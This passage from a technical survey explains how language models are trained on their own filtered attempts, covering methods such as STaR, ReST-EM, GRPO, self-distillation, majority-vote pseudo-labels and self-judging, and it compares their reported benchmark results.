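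Their explanation is that the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. A human solution contains many tokens to which the model gives low probability, some because the mathematics is unfamiliar and some just because of the wording. Both kinds raise the fine-tuning loss, so training adjusts the model to fit the wording as well as the mathematics, whereas a self-generated solution is already in the model's own wording.

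The test can't show that human solutions are unnecessary, because it left out about 2,500 questions that the model never solved and for which only human solutions were available. The model-written solutions also didn't have to come from the model being trained. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own, probably because the large model had solved more of the questions. Both kinds of training used the same human-written questions and answer key. Singh and colleagues say the main limitations of their method are that it needs such questions and a reward function that someone has designed or trained.

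### Effects on repeated attempts

Singh and colleagues found that a model trained on its own successes had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested, usually with the biggest difference at k = 1. Pass@k might have fallen for large k if training had made the model more reliable by narrowing it to a few ways of solving a problem. Choosing the most common answer among 64 attempts gave the trained model 48.82% on MATH, against 44.02% for the base model.

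The pattern still suggests that the loop mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. So do the improvements by difficulty, which were largest on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and smaller on those it solved less often. The calculation with 32 attempts predicts this difference, since the hardest problems supply few or no examples. Researchers disagree about how far the loop adds new abilities.

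### Choosing which problems to attempt

A cap balances the training set only after the model has made its attempts, so it doesn't save the computing time spent on the surplus. Koh and colleagues instead choose which problems the model attempts. They found that over ten rounds of the ordinary loop on a set of science questions, easy problems entered the training set 10 to 13 times and hard ones once or twice. The imbalance persisted across six datasets, where on average 91.2% of problems in the most trained quarter and 72.4% of those in the least trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

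The AdaSTaR method records when the model last attempted each problem and what share of its attempts in that round were correct. It puts the least recently attempted problems first and breaks ties by putting those with the lowest success rate first. The model works through the problems in this order until it has enough correct solutions for the round. The training loop already produces both numbers, so recording them adds almost no overhead.

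When the model prioritized hard problems, more of the reasoning behind its correct answers was flawed. GPT-4o judged samples of this reasoning on four datasets and found flaws 9% more often on average. As in STaR, lucky guesses would explain this, since they probably make up a larger share of correct answers on hard problems.

AdaSTaR therefore moves on to new problems more slowly while the model is weak. Let α be the model's training accuracy in the current round. AdaSTaR moves only a fraction α² of the problems just attempted to the back of the queue, starting with the hardest. The rest keep their places and soon come up again. If α is 0.5, a quarter of the problems move back and the easier three quarters stay near the front. When α reaches 0.9, 81% move back, so the next round contains mostly new problems.

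AdaSTaR had the highest test accuracy on all six datasets, counting a tie on GSM8K. Its average was 77.8%, against 75.9% for the same loop with random selection. It used 58.6% less compute on average than the most accurate other method on each dataset, with reductions from 19.2% to 93.7%. Without the α rule, average accuracy fell to 68.3%, again mostly because of a drop on CLadder.

Better selection did not help when the starting model was too weak. No version of the loop improved the GSM8K score of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, so Koh and colleagues switched to Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about the same size but better at mathematics.

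*EmbodiedMind* (2026) uses a simpler filter when training models for robots. The base model attempts each problem several times. The training set includes problems it solves on only some attempts and a limited number it always solves, but excludes those it never solves.

### Compared with online reinforcement learning

ReST-EM collects a large dataset with a frozen model and then trains on it. Online reinforcement learning draws small batches from the current model throughout training, and it usually learns from failures as well as successes. A fair comparison has to separate the effect of when the data is collected from the effect of learning from failures.

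*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) kept the sampling the same and varied only the update. In every iteration, the current model made four attempts at each of 1,024 mathematics problems. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) trains on the correct attempts and continues from the latest weights, so it amounts to rejection sampling fine-tuning with many very small rounds. RAFT++ adds a correction for taking several training steps on one batch. It scales each token's update by how much the token's probability has changed since the model wrote it, and stops moving the probability further once that change passes a limit.

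They compared these with three reinforcement-learning methods. Reinforce is the plain policy gradient, here with a reward of 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. PPO, an older standard method, trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, giving it the weight

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If three in four succeed, each success gets only 0.58. Rare successes therefore count for more, which is another way, besides a cap, to correct the imbalance between easy and hard problems. When all four attempts have the same result, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training.

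The table gives average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by less than a point on both models. Using failed attempts did not help by itself, since Reinforce used them and did worse than RAFT++. In further tests on the Llama model, Reinforce improved most when it ignored problems on which every attempt had failed, as GRPO does automatically.

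RAFT++, which trains on successes alone, learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations and then slowed down. By then its attempts had become much less varied, so it found fewer new solutions. GRPO kept more variety and overtook it, so a short run makes training on successes alone look better than a longer run would. When Xiong and colleagues relaxed the limit on how far a token's probability could rise, RAFT++ kept more of its variety and improved in the later stages.

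*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports a much larger difference on programming tasks. Its offline method is ReST-EM with a different loss, DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains on pairs of attempts and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. After two rounds, this method raised the average score of the open model Qwen3-8B over six benchmarks from 0.503 to 0.526. GRPO reached 0.590. On three other models, the offline method raised the average by at most 0.015, and in one case lowered it slightly.

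These results are weaker evidence against filtered fine-tuning than they look. The offline method didn't use ReST-EM's imitation loss. The GRPO runs had two extra reward terms to stabilize training, and all the methods shared one very small learning rate, whereas Xiong and colleagues tuned each method separately. The ReST experiments found the opposite ranking, with filtered training scoring 77.8 after one Grow step and PPO scoring 71.6. PPO also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. This suggests that PPO was exploiting the scoring model.

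Zhoubian and colleagues' main proposal combines the two approaches. The model first makes a batch of attempts offline. The software drops problems on which all attempts get similar rewards, and for the others it keeps the first few lines of the best attempt. GRPO then trains the model on both the original problems and these partial solutions, which the model completes itself. When the first lines are already right, the model succeeds more often on problems it almost never solves from scratch.

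With Qwen3-8B, combining filtering with partial solutions scored 0.655. In a smaller controlled test on one programming benchmark, filtering alone raised GRPO's score from 0.180 to 0.193, partial solutions alone raised it to 0.190, and using both raised it to 0.207. Sampling the offline attempts also saved time overall. In a run with Llama-3-8B, the combination reached a 9% improvement after 71 hours, including sampling time, while plain GRPO took 207 hours.

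### Rejection sampling in current training

Developers now mostly use rejection sampling together with reinforcement learning. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers who have a reliable reward model commonly fine-tune first and then apply reinforcement learning, and this order typically gives the best reported results. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce, and fine-tuning can make them frequent enough. Koh and colleagues report that the training of two 2025 reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, included a fine-tuning stage of this kind, partly to deal with reasoning that mixed languages or ran too long.

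*Zephyrus-R1* uses rejection sampling fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and the two in sequence. The number of usable examples depends heavily on the starting model. For a 27-billion-parameter model, 55.0% of attempts were fully correct and used the required tool, compared with 31.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning can also supply examples for fine-tuning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of an openly released model, describes adding successful trajectories from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to the fine-tuning data, so that the main model learns from solutions found in those runs.

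*MintAct* (2026) uses the same idea to merge several models into one agent that works with phones, desktop computers, websites and images. It first trains a separate specialist for each area with reinforcement learning. The specialists then attempt the training tasks, another model judges which attempts succeeded, and a single general model is fine-tuned on the successful ones. The judge kept about 37,800 trajectories for phones, 21,000 for desktops, 7,000 for the web and 24,000 for image tasks, and the fine-tuning gave each area equal weight. One pass over the tasks produced enough correct trajectories in the first three areas, but the image tasks needed four passes.

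The term "rejection sampling" can also cover training on another model's attempts. In *WEFT* (2026), the model being trained learns from a separate teacher model's successful attempts. If the teacher fails one task in a sequence, the software restores the state from before that task and has the teacher try again, up to a fixed number of times. The earlier successful work stays in the training data.

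## Using failed attempts

A model learns nothing directly from a problem if all its attempts fail, whether it trains only on its successes or with GRPO. Training on other problems may still help the model solve it later, as training on short sums helped with longer ones in STaR, but progress ends when the model stops solving new problems.

A failed attempt marked only as wrong carries little information, since it rules out one solution among many. Researchers have therefore paired failed attempts with extra information, such as the correct answer, an error message or a successful attempt for comparison. But the model may learn to rely on this information, which it won't have on new problems.

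### Showing the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues complete STaR with a step called rationalization. They give the model the correct answer to each question it got wrong and ask for reasoning that leads to that answer. For a multiple-choice question, the prompt marks the right option as correct. One of the worked examples is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct and an explanation that grocery items go there before checkout. The model writes similar reasoning for the question it failed. If it arrives at the right option, the software saves the question and the reasoning without the hint, so the fine-tuned model learns to produce the reasoning unaided.

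Rejection sampling draws from q\*, the ideal training distribution in ReST-EM, by sampling until the model succeeds. Rationalization approximates q\* by putting the answer in the prompt, which can work even when the success rate is close to zero. However, the hint can lead the model to write reasoning it would almost never produce without it, and STaR doesn't correct for this difference.

| | Without hints | With hints |
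|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA accuracy | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| Training questions used | 69.7% | 86.7%, of which 8.5 points needed a hint |
| GSM8K accuracy | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Training questions used | 25.0% | 28.7%, of which 0.5 points needed a hint |

On CommonsenseQA, half of the added training questions came from hints, and the improved model solved the other half without them. On GSM8K, hints added only about 37 of the 7,473 training questions. GPT-J failed more than 70% of the training questions even with the answer in the prompt, probably because a word problem needs a chain of calculations that ends at the right number, while a multiple-choice question only needs an argument for one option. The version with hints also ran for ten more rounds, so even the 0.6-point gain may not have come from the hints.

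Rationalization was more useful for addition. After one round of fine-tuning, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32%, and the model learned several digit lengths at once instead of one after another.

Once the answer is in the prompt, checking the final answer is a weak test of the reasoning, because the model can write anything and then copy the marked option. Zelikman and colleagues describe a common error in which the model claims that the answer must have some property from the question, asserts that its chosen option has it, and stops there. A model can write this kind of text for almost any marked option, and training on it teaches the model to justify conclusions without working them out. Singh and colleagues didn't use rationalization in ReST-EM, and reported that in preliminary experiments it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but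 incorrect reasoning.

Sampling at a higher temperature, which Zelikman and colleagues rejected in favour of hints, has the same drawback. Which method does more harm probably depends on how easily the model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Repairing the attempt

An environment often returns more than a verdict. A program that fails its tests, for example, may produce an error message with the line and the input that caused the problem. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Re-ReST*, use such feedback to repair failed attempts before training:

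1. The agent tries each task three times, and the successful attempts go into the training set.
2. A second model, the reflector, reads each failed attempt and the feedback on it, then writes one corrected version.
3. The environment checks the correction, which joins the training set only if it passes.

The reflector starts from the same base model as the agent but has separate weights. It first trains on pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task, and on its own successful corrections. After training, the agent works without the reflector.

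On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, the ordinary loop raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model from 20.0% to 27.6%. Repairs increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 2,500 and raised accuracy to 29.6%. On ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a text-based simulation, the ordinary loop raised the success rate of a smaller Llama 2 model from 8.9% to 37.3%, and repairs added 14.1 percentage points. The ALFWorld feedback showed only whether the agent had succeeded, so the reflector had to find the mistake from the record of the attempt. Some of the gain from repairs may come from giving failed tasks another try.

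A repaired attempt is safer to train on than a rationalized one because it has to work in the environment. But it can still rely on information that the agent won't have. Suppose an agent looks for a mug in three cupboards and then runs out of steps. The reflector's input shows that those cupboards were empty, so it may write an attempt that goes straight to the fourth. That attempt succeeds, but nothing in the agent's observations justifies skipping the first three cupboards, so an agent trained on it learns to guess.

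### Repairing the task

Revision can also mean changing the task. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called AutoInteract to train coding models to work with people who explain what they want over several messages. It starts with a programming task that already has tests. A language model then simulates a user who reveals the requirements gradually, changes them or reports bugs. AutoInteract revises this conversation but leaves the tests unchanged.

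A conversation must be valid, reveal nothing about the solution, resemble a real exchange and have the right difficulty. To check the difficulty, the pipeline has the model to be trained and a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, each write three solutions, which it scores with the tests. The model to be trained must score at most 40% and Kimi-K2.6 at least 70%. If a conversation fails any of these checks, the pipeline uses the reason for the failure to write a new version, up to five times.

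For a model with 4 billion weights, revision raised the share of accepted conversations from 9.4% to 28.1% for algorithmic problems and from 26.6% to 50.9% for changes to existing software. These percentages measure how many usable training tasks the pipeline produced, not how many problems the model solved. Before revision, 83.2% of the algorithmic conversations were rejected because they were too easy. In one software example, the first version pointed to the necessary change, and the weaker model scored 67%. The second version left out too much, and the stronger model's score fell to 67%. The third restored some of the missing details, and the weaker model scored 25% while the stronger scored 100%.

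The model then trained on the accepted conversations with reinforcement learning. Its average accuracy on a programming benchmark and a conversational version of it rose from 29.9% to 43.0%, compared with 36.9% after the same training on the original tasks. Failures help the pipeline find tasks that are difficult but solvable.

A broken or incomplete task also looks difficult, and training on it would reward guesses about what the user left out. Requiring a stronger model to succeed helps exclude such tasks if the scores are reliable. When Li and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model's judgement during data generation, the average score across three benchmarks fell from 34.0% to 25.0%. Kimi-K2.6 also plays the user and judges the conversations, so the trained model may adapt to its habits, although the simulated users imitate records of real ones.

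### Failures as negative examples

A failure can also be useful without any repair, as an example of what to avoid. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, use failures to train a separate verifier. The model that solves the problems still trains only on correct solutions. The verifier trains with DPO on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct (y⁺) and one incorrect (y⁻), to lower the loss

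L = − log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) ), where s(y) = β · log [ V(y | x) / G(y | x) ]

V is the probability the verifier gives to a solution, and G is the probability given by a fixed copy of the verifier from before training. β is a constant, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the verifier makes correct solutions more likely relative to incorrect ones. For a new problem, the solver writes many candidate solutions, and the software picks the one with the highest V.

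After three rounds with 16 attempts per problem, V-STaR's test accuracy was 4 to 17 points higher than that of earlier self-improvement and verification methods. However, V-STaR chose the best of 64 candidates, while models trained by ordinary self-improvement got one attempt, so some of the gain over them comes from extra computation at test time. The solver also learns nothing from the failed attempts. Because the verifier's training labels depend only on final answers, it can learn to prefer flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

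Training the solver itself on failures is harder, because most failed solutions contain correct steps. If a six-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step, making the whole solution less likely also discourages the three correct steps before it. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, therefore look for the step where a solution went wrong. They have the model complete the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it succeeds half the time from the third step and never from the fourth, they call the fourth step the "first pit". They then train the model with DPO, pairing a correct solution with the failed one cut off after the pit.

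The per-step comparison also helps with solutions that reach the right answer but contain bad steps. Training on more of these solutions can make accuracy level off or even fall. If completions from a bad step usually fail, the model can learn from the comparison to avoid that step.

Setlur and colleagues found that DPO on whole solutions stopped helping much as the number of problems grew, whereas the per-step version did as well as training on eight times as many correct examples. That improvement is smaller than it sounds, because errors fell slowly as data grew. The error rate was roughly proportional to D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the size of the training set. By that trend, eight times as much data would remove about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also still depended on stronger models, since GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training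 problems and their first solutions.

When training judges a step by what the current model can do with it, a sound but difficult approach may look like a mistake because the model can't finish it. Training will then steer the model away from that approach.

### Learning from the error message

Re-ReST can train its agent on a failure only after the reflector has repaired it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, remove this requirement with a method called SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), which uses one model as both student and teacher:

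1. The student attempts the problem without help.
2. The environment runs the attempt and returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the feedback in its prompt, computes how likely it would now be to write each token of the attempt. It writes nothing new.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In one example, the model has to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and its answer includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model rereads its code with this feedback, the part that puts n in the range becomes less likely, while most other tokens barely change. The update for token yₜ has the weight

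Aₜ = log [ P(yₜ | x, f, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

where f is the feedback. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, its weight is −2.2, and a token with the same probability in both cases gets 0. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same weight. SDPO also compares the probabilities of about 100 alternatives at each position, so the student learns what to write instead.

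When another attempt in the batch solved the same problem, the teacher also receives that solution. Hübotter and colleagues tested several combinations with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems.

| Information in the teacher's prompt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Output from the environment | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
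| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Including the failed attempt made results worse because the teacher tended to repeat it. In the main experiment, SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful solutions, which is close to Re-ReST, reached 42.7% and caused slightly more forgetting. The feedback came from a random half of each problem's tests and the final score from the full set, so these results mainly measure how well the model learned problems it had practised.

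The method can also learn from a problem before solving it for the first time. Hübotter and colleagues picked nine problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the prompt without changing the weights. Even the teacher almost never solved these problems at the start, but its corrections still helped the student improve. The size of SDPO's advantage is uncertain because the test included only nine problems.

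SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Misleading feedback would also produce misleading corrections. Another problem is that the teacher can drift along with the student. When the teacher always used the latest weights, accuracy peaked at 36.1% before training broke down. A teacher fixed at the original weights reached 48.8%, and one that could move only a limited distance from them reached 50.6%.

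Later methods change what the teacher is given or what it does. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second attempt using feedback, then trains it to do as well on its first attempt. For tasks with few successes, *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) adds written reflections and saved solutions to the teacher's prompt. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) applies self-distillation to agents. The teacher rescores each recorded action given its outcome, whether or not the action succeeded.

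### When the teacher knows too much

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) works much like SDPO, but the teacher sees a worked solution instead of an error message. As in rationalization, the model receives the answer, but here it uses the answer to score reasoning it wrote without help. A full solution can be too specific, because, as *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) points out, it ties general mathematical relations to one final answer, one order of steps and one choice of words. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that the student may learn shortcuts it can't use without the solution and may come to reason in less varied ways.

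The student may also copy the teacher's confidence without having its knowledge. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO made answers up to 11 times shorter, with fewer interruptions such as "Wait" and "Hmm". They consider this more efficient reasoning, and accuracy rose in those tests. But a model that can't see the solution sometimes needs to stop and reconsider. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) cites studies in which a better-informed teacher discouraged the student from expressing uncertainty and reconsidering.

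Qiu and Agarwal also tested whether the worked solution helps the student. With the solution, the teacher solved 41% to 64% of problems that it could almost never solve without it. But it flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of partial solutions that contained an error. A teacher can apparently follow a correct solution without identifying where the student's reasoning failed.

The largest gains came when the teacher ran in "thinking" mode, reasoning at length before answering, and the student did not. In that setting, teachers without the solution trained better students than teachers with it, by 15.2 points for a model with 4 billion weights and 8.6 points for one with 8 billion. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the thinking mode. These experiments used worked solutions in mathematics and don't show whether error messages have the same problem. In SDPO, accuracy varied by several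 points with the kind of feedback, which suggests that the information given to the teacher matters there.

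## Running the loop without human answers or human tasks

Every loop so far has used something outside the model to help judge the attempts, but many questions have no such check. A model can still attempt such a question many times and compare the answers. If a problem has only one correct answer, all correct attempts give that answer, while mistaken attempts often give different ones, so the most common answer is usually a better guess than the answer from a single attempt.

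### Voting in place of an answer key

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained a model on the results of such votes. They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, write 32 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They then treated the most common final answer as correct and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached it.

In one of their examples, the model has to work out what a family spends on a 10-dollar appetizer, four 20-dollar main courses and a 20% tip. Three of its solutions gave 108, 96 and 108 dollars. The food costs 90 dollars, so the total with the tip is 108, and the solution that gave 96 left out the appetizer. The vote removes that solution without anyone supplying the correct answer.

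On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy with one attempt from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly matching the 74.4% that a vote over many attempts had reached before training. This is expert iteration again, with the vote as the expert. Voting also became more accurate, reaching 82.1% with the trained model. Training on the winning answers without the reasoning gave a smaller gain, to 61.6%.

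After training on questions from six datasets, the model also improved on every other dataset Huang and colleagues tried, for instance from 35.8% to 39.0% on a set of algebra questions and from 68.8% to 79.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. People still supplied the training questions and a few worked examples, and they chose tasks with short answers that software could compare. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that a majority vote only works when answers can match exactly, as in arithmetic or multiple-choice questions. It doesn't work for summaries, because two good summaries of a report will almost never be identical.

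### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the model forgets the appetizer more often than it remembers it. Then 96 wins the vote, the correct solutions go in the bin, and the model trains on the mistake. The effect over several rounds follows from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the previous model, and the best update under that penalty is

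P_new(a | x) ∝ P_old(a | x) · exp(r(a) / β)

where a is a final answer, r(a) is 1 for the winner of the vote and 0 for every other answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the shares change as follows.

| Round | Answer that starts in first place | Answer that starts in second place |
|---|---|---|
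| Before training | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 62% | 24% |
| 2 | 77% | 15% |
| 3 | 87% | 8% |

If the right answer, 108, is the most common at the start, three rounds make an unreliable model reliable on this problem. If 96 is the most common, the numbers are identical, but the model ends up almost never giving the right answer. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer wins a larger share of the vote each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that on complex problems the most common answer may reflect a systematic error.

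Drawing more attempts doesn't help with a systematic error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why a vote can go wrong. The model may favour the wrong answer, or it may favour the right one and lose the vote by bad luck in the sampling. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that one attempt is correct and m the number of attempts. If ρ is at least ½ + γ, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most

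exp(−2mγ²)

and if ρ is at most ½ − γ, the chance that the vote is wrong is at least 1 minus that amount. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time wins a vote of 9 attempts about 73% of the time and a vote of 65 attempts about 95% of the time. A model that is right 40% of the time gets the correct result from 27% of the smaller votes and only 5% of the larger ones.

Wang and colleagues' method makes updates more cautious when the vote is split, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. It only addresses errors caused by unlucky samples. They acknowledge that, without outside information, a wrong answer with a large majority looks just as trustworthy as a right one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also focuses on weak majorities, accepting the majority answer only when agreement is strong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*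 adds outside information by checking answers with a tool, which can overturn a wrong majority answer.

How often the majority is right depends on the model and the questions. Huang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, answers with a larger share of the vote were more often correct. They kept every solution that reached the winning answer, so wrong winning answers usually added fewer solutions to the training set than correct ones.

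### Practising on the test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, combined voting with reinforcement learning and trained the model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The model makes 64 attempts at a question, and the most common answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the attempts, with a reward of 1 for those that match the label and 0 for the rest. The next vote uses the updated model. The table shows accuracy with a single attempt.

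| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Llama 3.1 8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition problems) | 12.9% | 40.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% | 68.1% | 23.3% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the result was close to what the same training achieved with the true answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on, so it did not just memorise answers to particular questions.

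Only part of this improvement is better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller Qwen model on each level separately. The gains were smaller on harder problems, with 45.4 points at the easiest level and 16.8 at the hardest. But before training, the model solved only 25.9% of the easiest problems, compared with 36.3% at the middle level, which is implausible if the scores measured only mathematical ability. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut them to 624. The untrained model probably often ran on without giving a usable answer, and learning to stop would account for part of the gain. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards, and other work that warned of contamination, where a model has already seen test problems in its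 original training text.

Zuo and colleagues have an explanation for why TTRL works even when many of the votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label either and correctly received a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

This explanation is weaker than it seems, because mostly correct rewards can still push the model towards a wrong answer. Suppose that out of 20 attempts at a question, 4 give the same wrong answer, 2 give the right answer, and 14 give various other wrong answers. The majority vote picks the wrong answer shared by the 4 attempts, so they get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The rewards for the 14 are correct, which makes 70% of all the rewards correct. But GRPO gives each of the 4 winning attempts a weight of 2 and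 every other attempt a weight of −0.5, including the 2 that were right, so the update still pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Rejection sampling fine-tuning would discard every attempt with a reward of 0 and train the model only on the 4 wrong solutions.

A more likely explanation is that learning carries over between questions. If training only strengthened the most common answer to each question, the model's accuracy on a single attempt could never exceed the original accuracy of its majority vote. On AMC, the smaller Qwen model ended more than 20 points above that level, and the accuracy of its votes also rose during training. Practice on questions where the majority was right must have changed the most common answer on others, either by improving the model's reasoning or by getting it to finish its solutions.

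### The model as its own judge

A vote compares attempts with each other, but a model can also judge a single attempt. This works for text that has no single correct answer. Zweiger and colleagues mention the example of self-rewarding language models, which use their own judgement as the reward, on the assumption that judging an output is often easier than producing it.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested that assumption. They define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's outputs when its own judgement decides how much weight each one gets:

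gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

J(f) is the true success rate of model f, and f[w] is the same model's output after weighting. When the weighting is a simple filter, the gap is the accuracy of the attempts the model approves minus the accuracy of all its attempts. Suppose half of a model's attempts are correct, and it approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. From 100 attempts it keeps 40 correct and 20 wrong, so 67% of the training set is correct and the gap is 17 points. If it approved 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero because the training set would be no more accurate than the unfiltered attempts.

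Measuring the gap before training shows how much there is to learn. This separates that potential gain from other effects of fine-tuning, such as getting the model to put its answer in the required format. Song and colleagues found that two of their models improved by more than the gap in the first round, and traced the extra gain to formatting.

They drew 128 attempts per problem from base models, which have had no training beyond the initial training on text, and had each model judge every attempt once. The models wrote out their reasoning before judging attempts at the word problems and sudokus. For the trivia questions, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". The table gives accuracy and gap for the Qwen2 family.

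| Model size (billions of weights) | Word problems (GSM8K): accuracy, gap | Trivia: accuracy, gap | 4×4 sudoku: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.2%, 0.2 | 6.5%, −0.1 | 0.7%, −0.1 |
| 1.5 | 48.8%, 1.3 | 13.9%, 0.0 | 0.6%, 0.0 |
| 7 | 76.4%, 2.4 | 29.1%, 0.8 | 2.1%, −0.1 |
| 72 | 81.7%, 2.5 | 41.5%, 0.3 | 8.8%, 17.0 |

For trivia, the gap is close to zero at every model size. Recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a model that doesn't know a fact can't find its mistake by rereading. Solving a sudoku takes search, but checking a solution only takes the rules. Even so, only the largest model could apply the rules well enough to benefit, and filtering nearly tripled its accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models' training text contained many examples of mathematics being checked but few of sudokus being checked.

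A gap of 2.5 points looks small compared with the 17.9 points that voting added to PaLM's accuracy on the same word problems. The comparison is rough because the models and procedures differ, but it suggests that agreement between attempts is the better evidence for this kind of problem. When models scored their own work from 1 to 10, they gave it a 10 more often than any other score.

Larger models have more to gain relative to the errors they still make. Song and colleagues divide each problem's gap by the model's distance from a perfect score. With some ways of judging, this relative gap grows with the amount of computing used in the original training. In the older Qwen1.5 family, it rose from about zero for the smallest model to 15% for the largest, although the 7-billion-parameter model scored below the 4-billion one. The gap widened when a stronger model judged the attempts and narrowed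 when a stronger model wrote them, because a stronger writer's mistakes are harder to spot. Combining several ways of judging also widened the gap. When an attempt had to pass all of them, the largest Qwen2 model's gap rose from 2.5 to 3.7 points.

### How long the improvement lasts

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on GSM8K with four Qwen1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion weights. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it didn't last noticeably longer in the larger models. With each round, the model judged a larger share of its remaining wrong attempts to be right. The chance of finding a correct answer among many attempts also fell, because the model settled on wrong answers to some questions. That chance didn't fall when they filtered the attempts using the true answers, which agrees with what Singh and colleagues found for ReST-EM. It did fall when a 72-billion-weight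 model judged the attempts of a 7-billion-weight one, so a stronger judge wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

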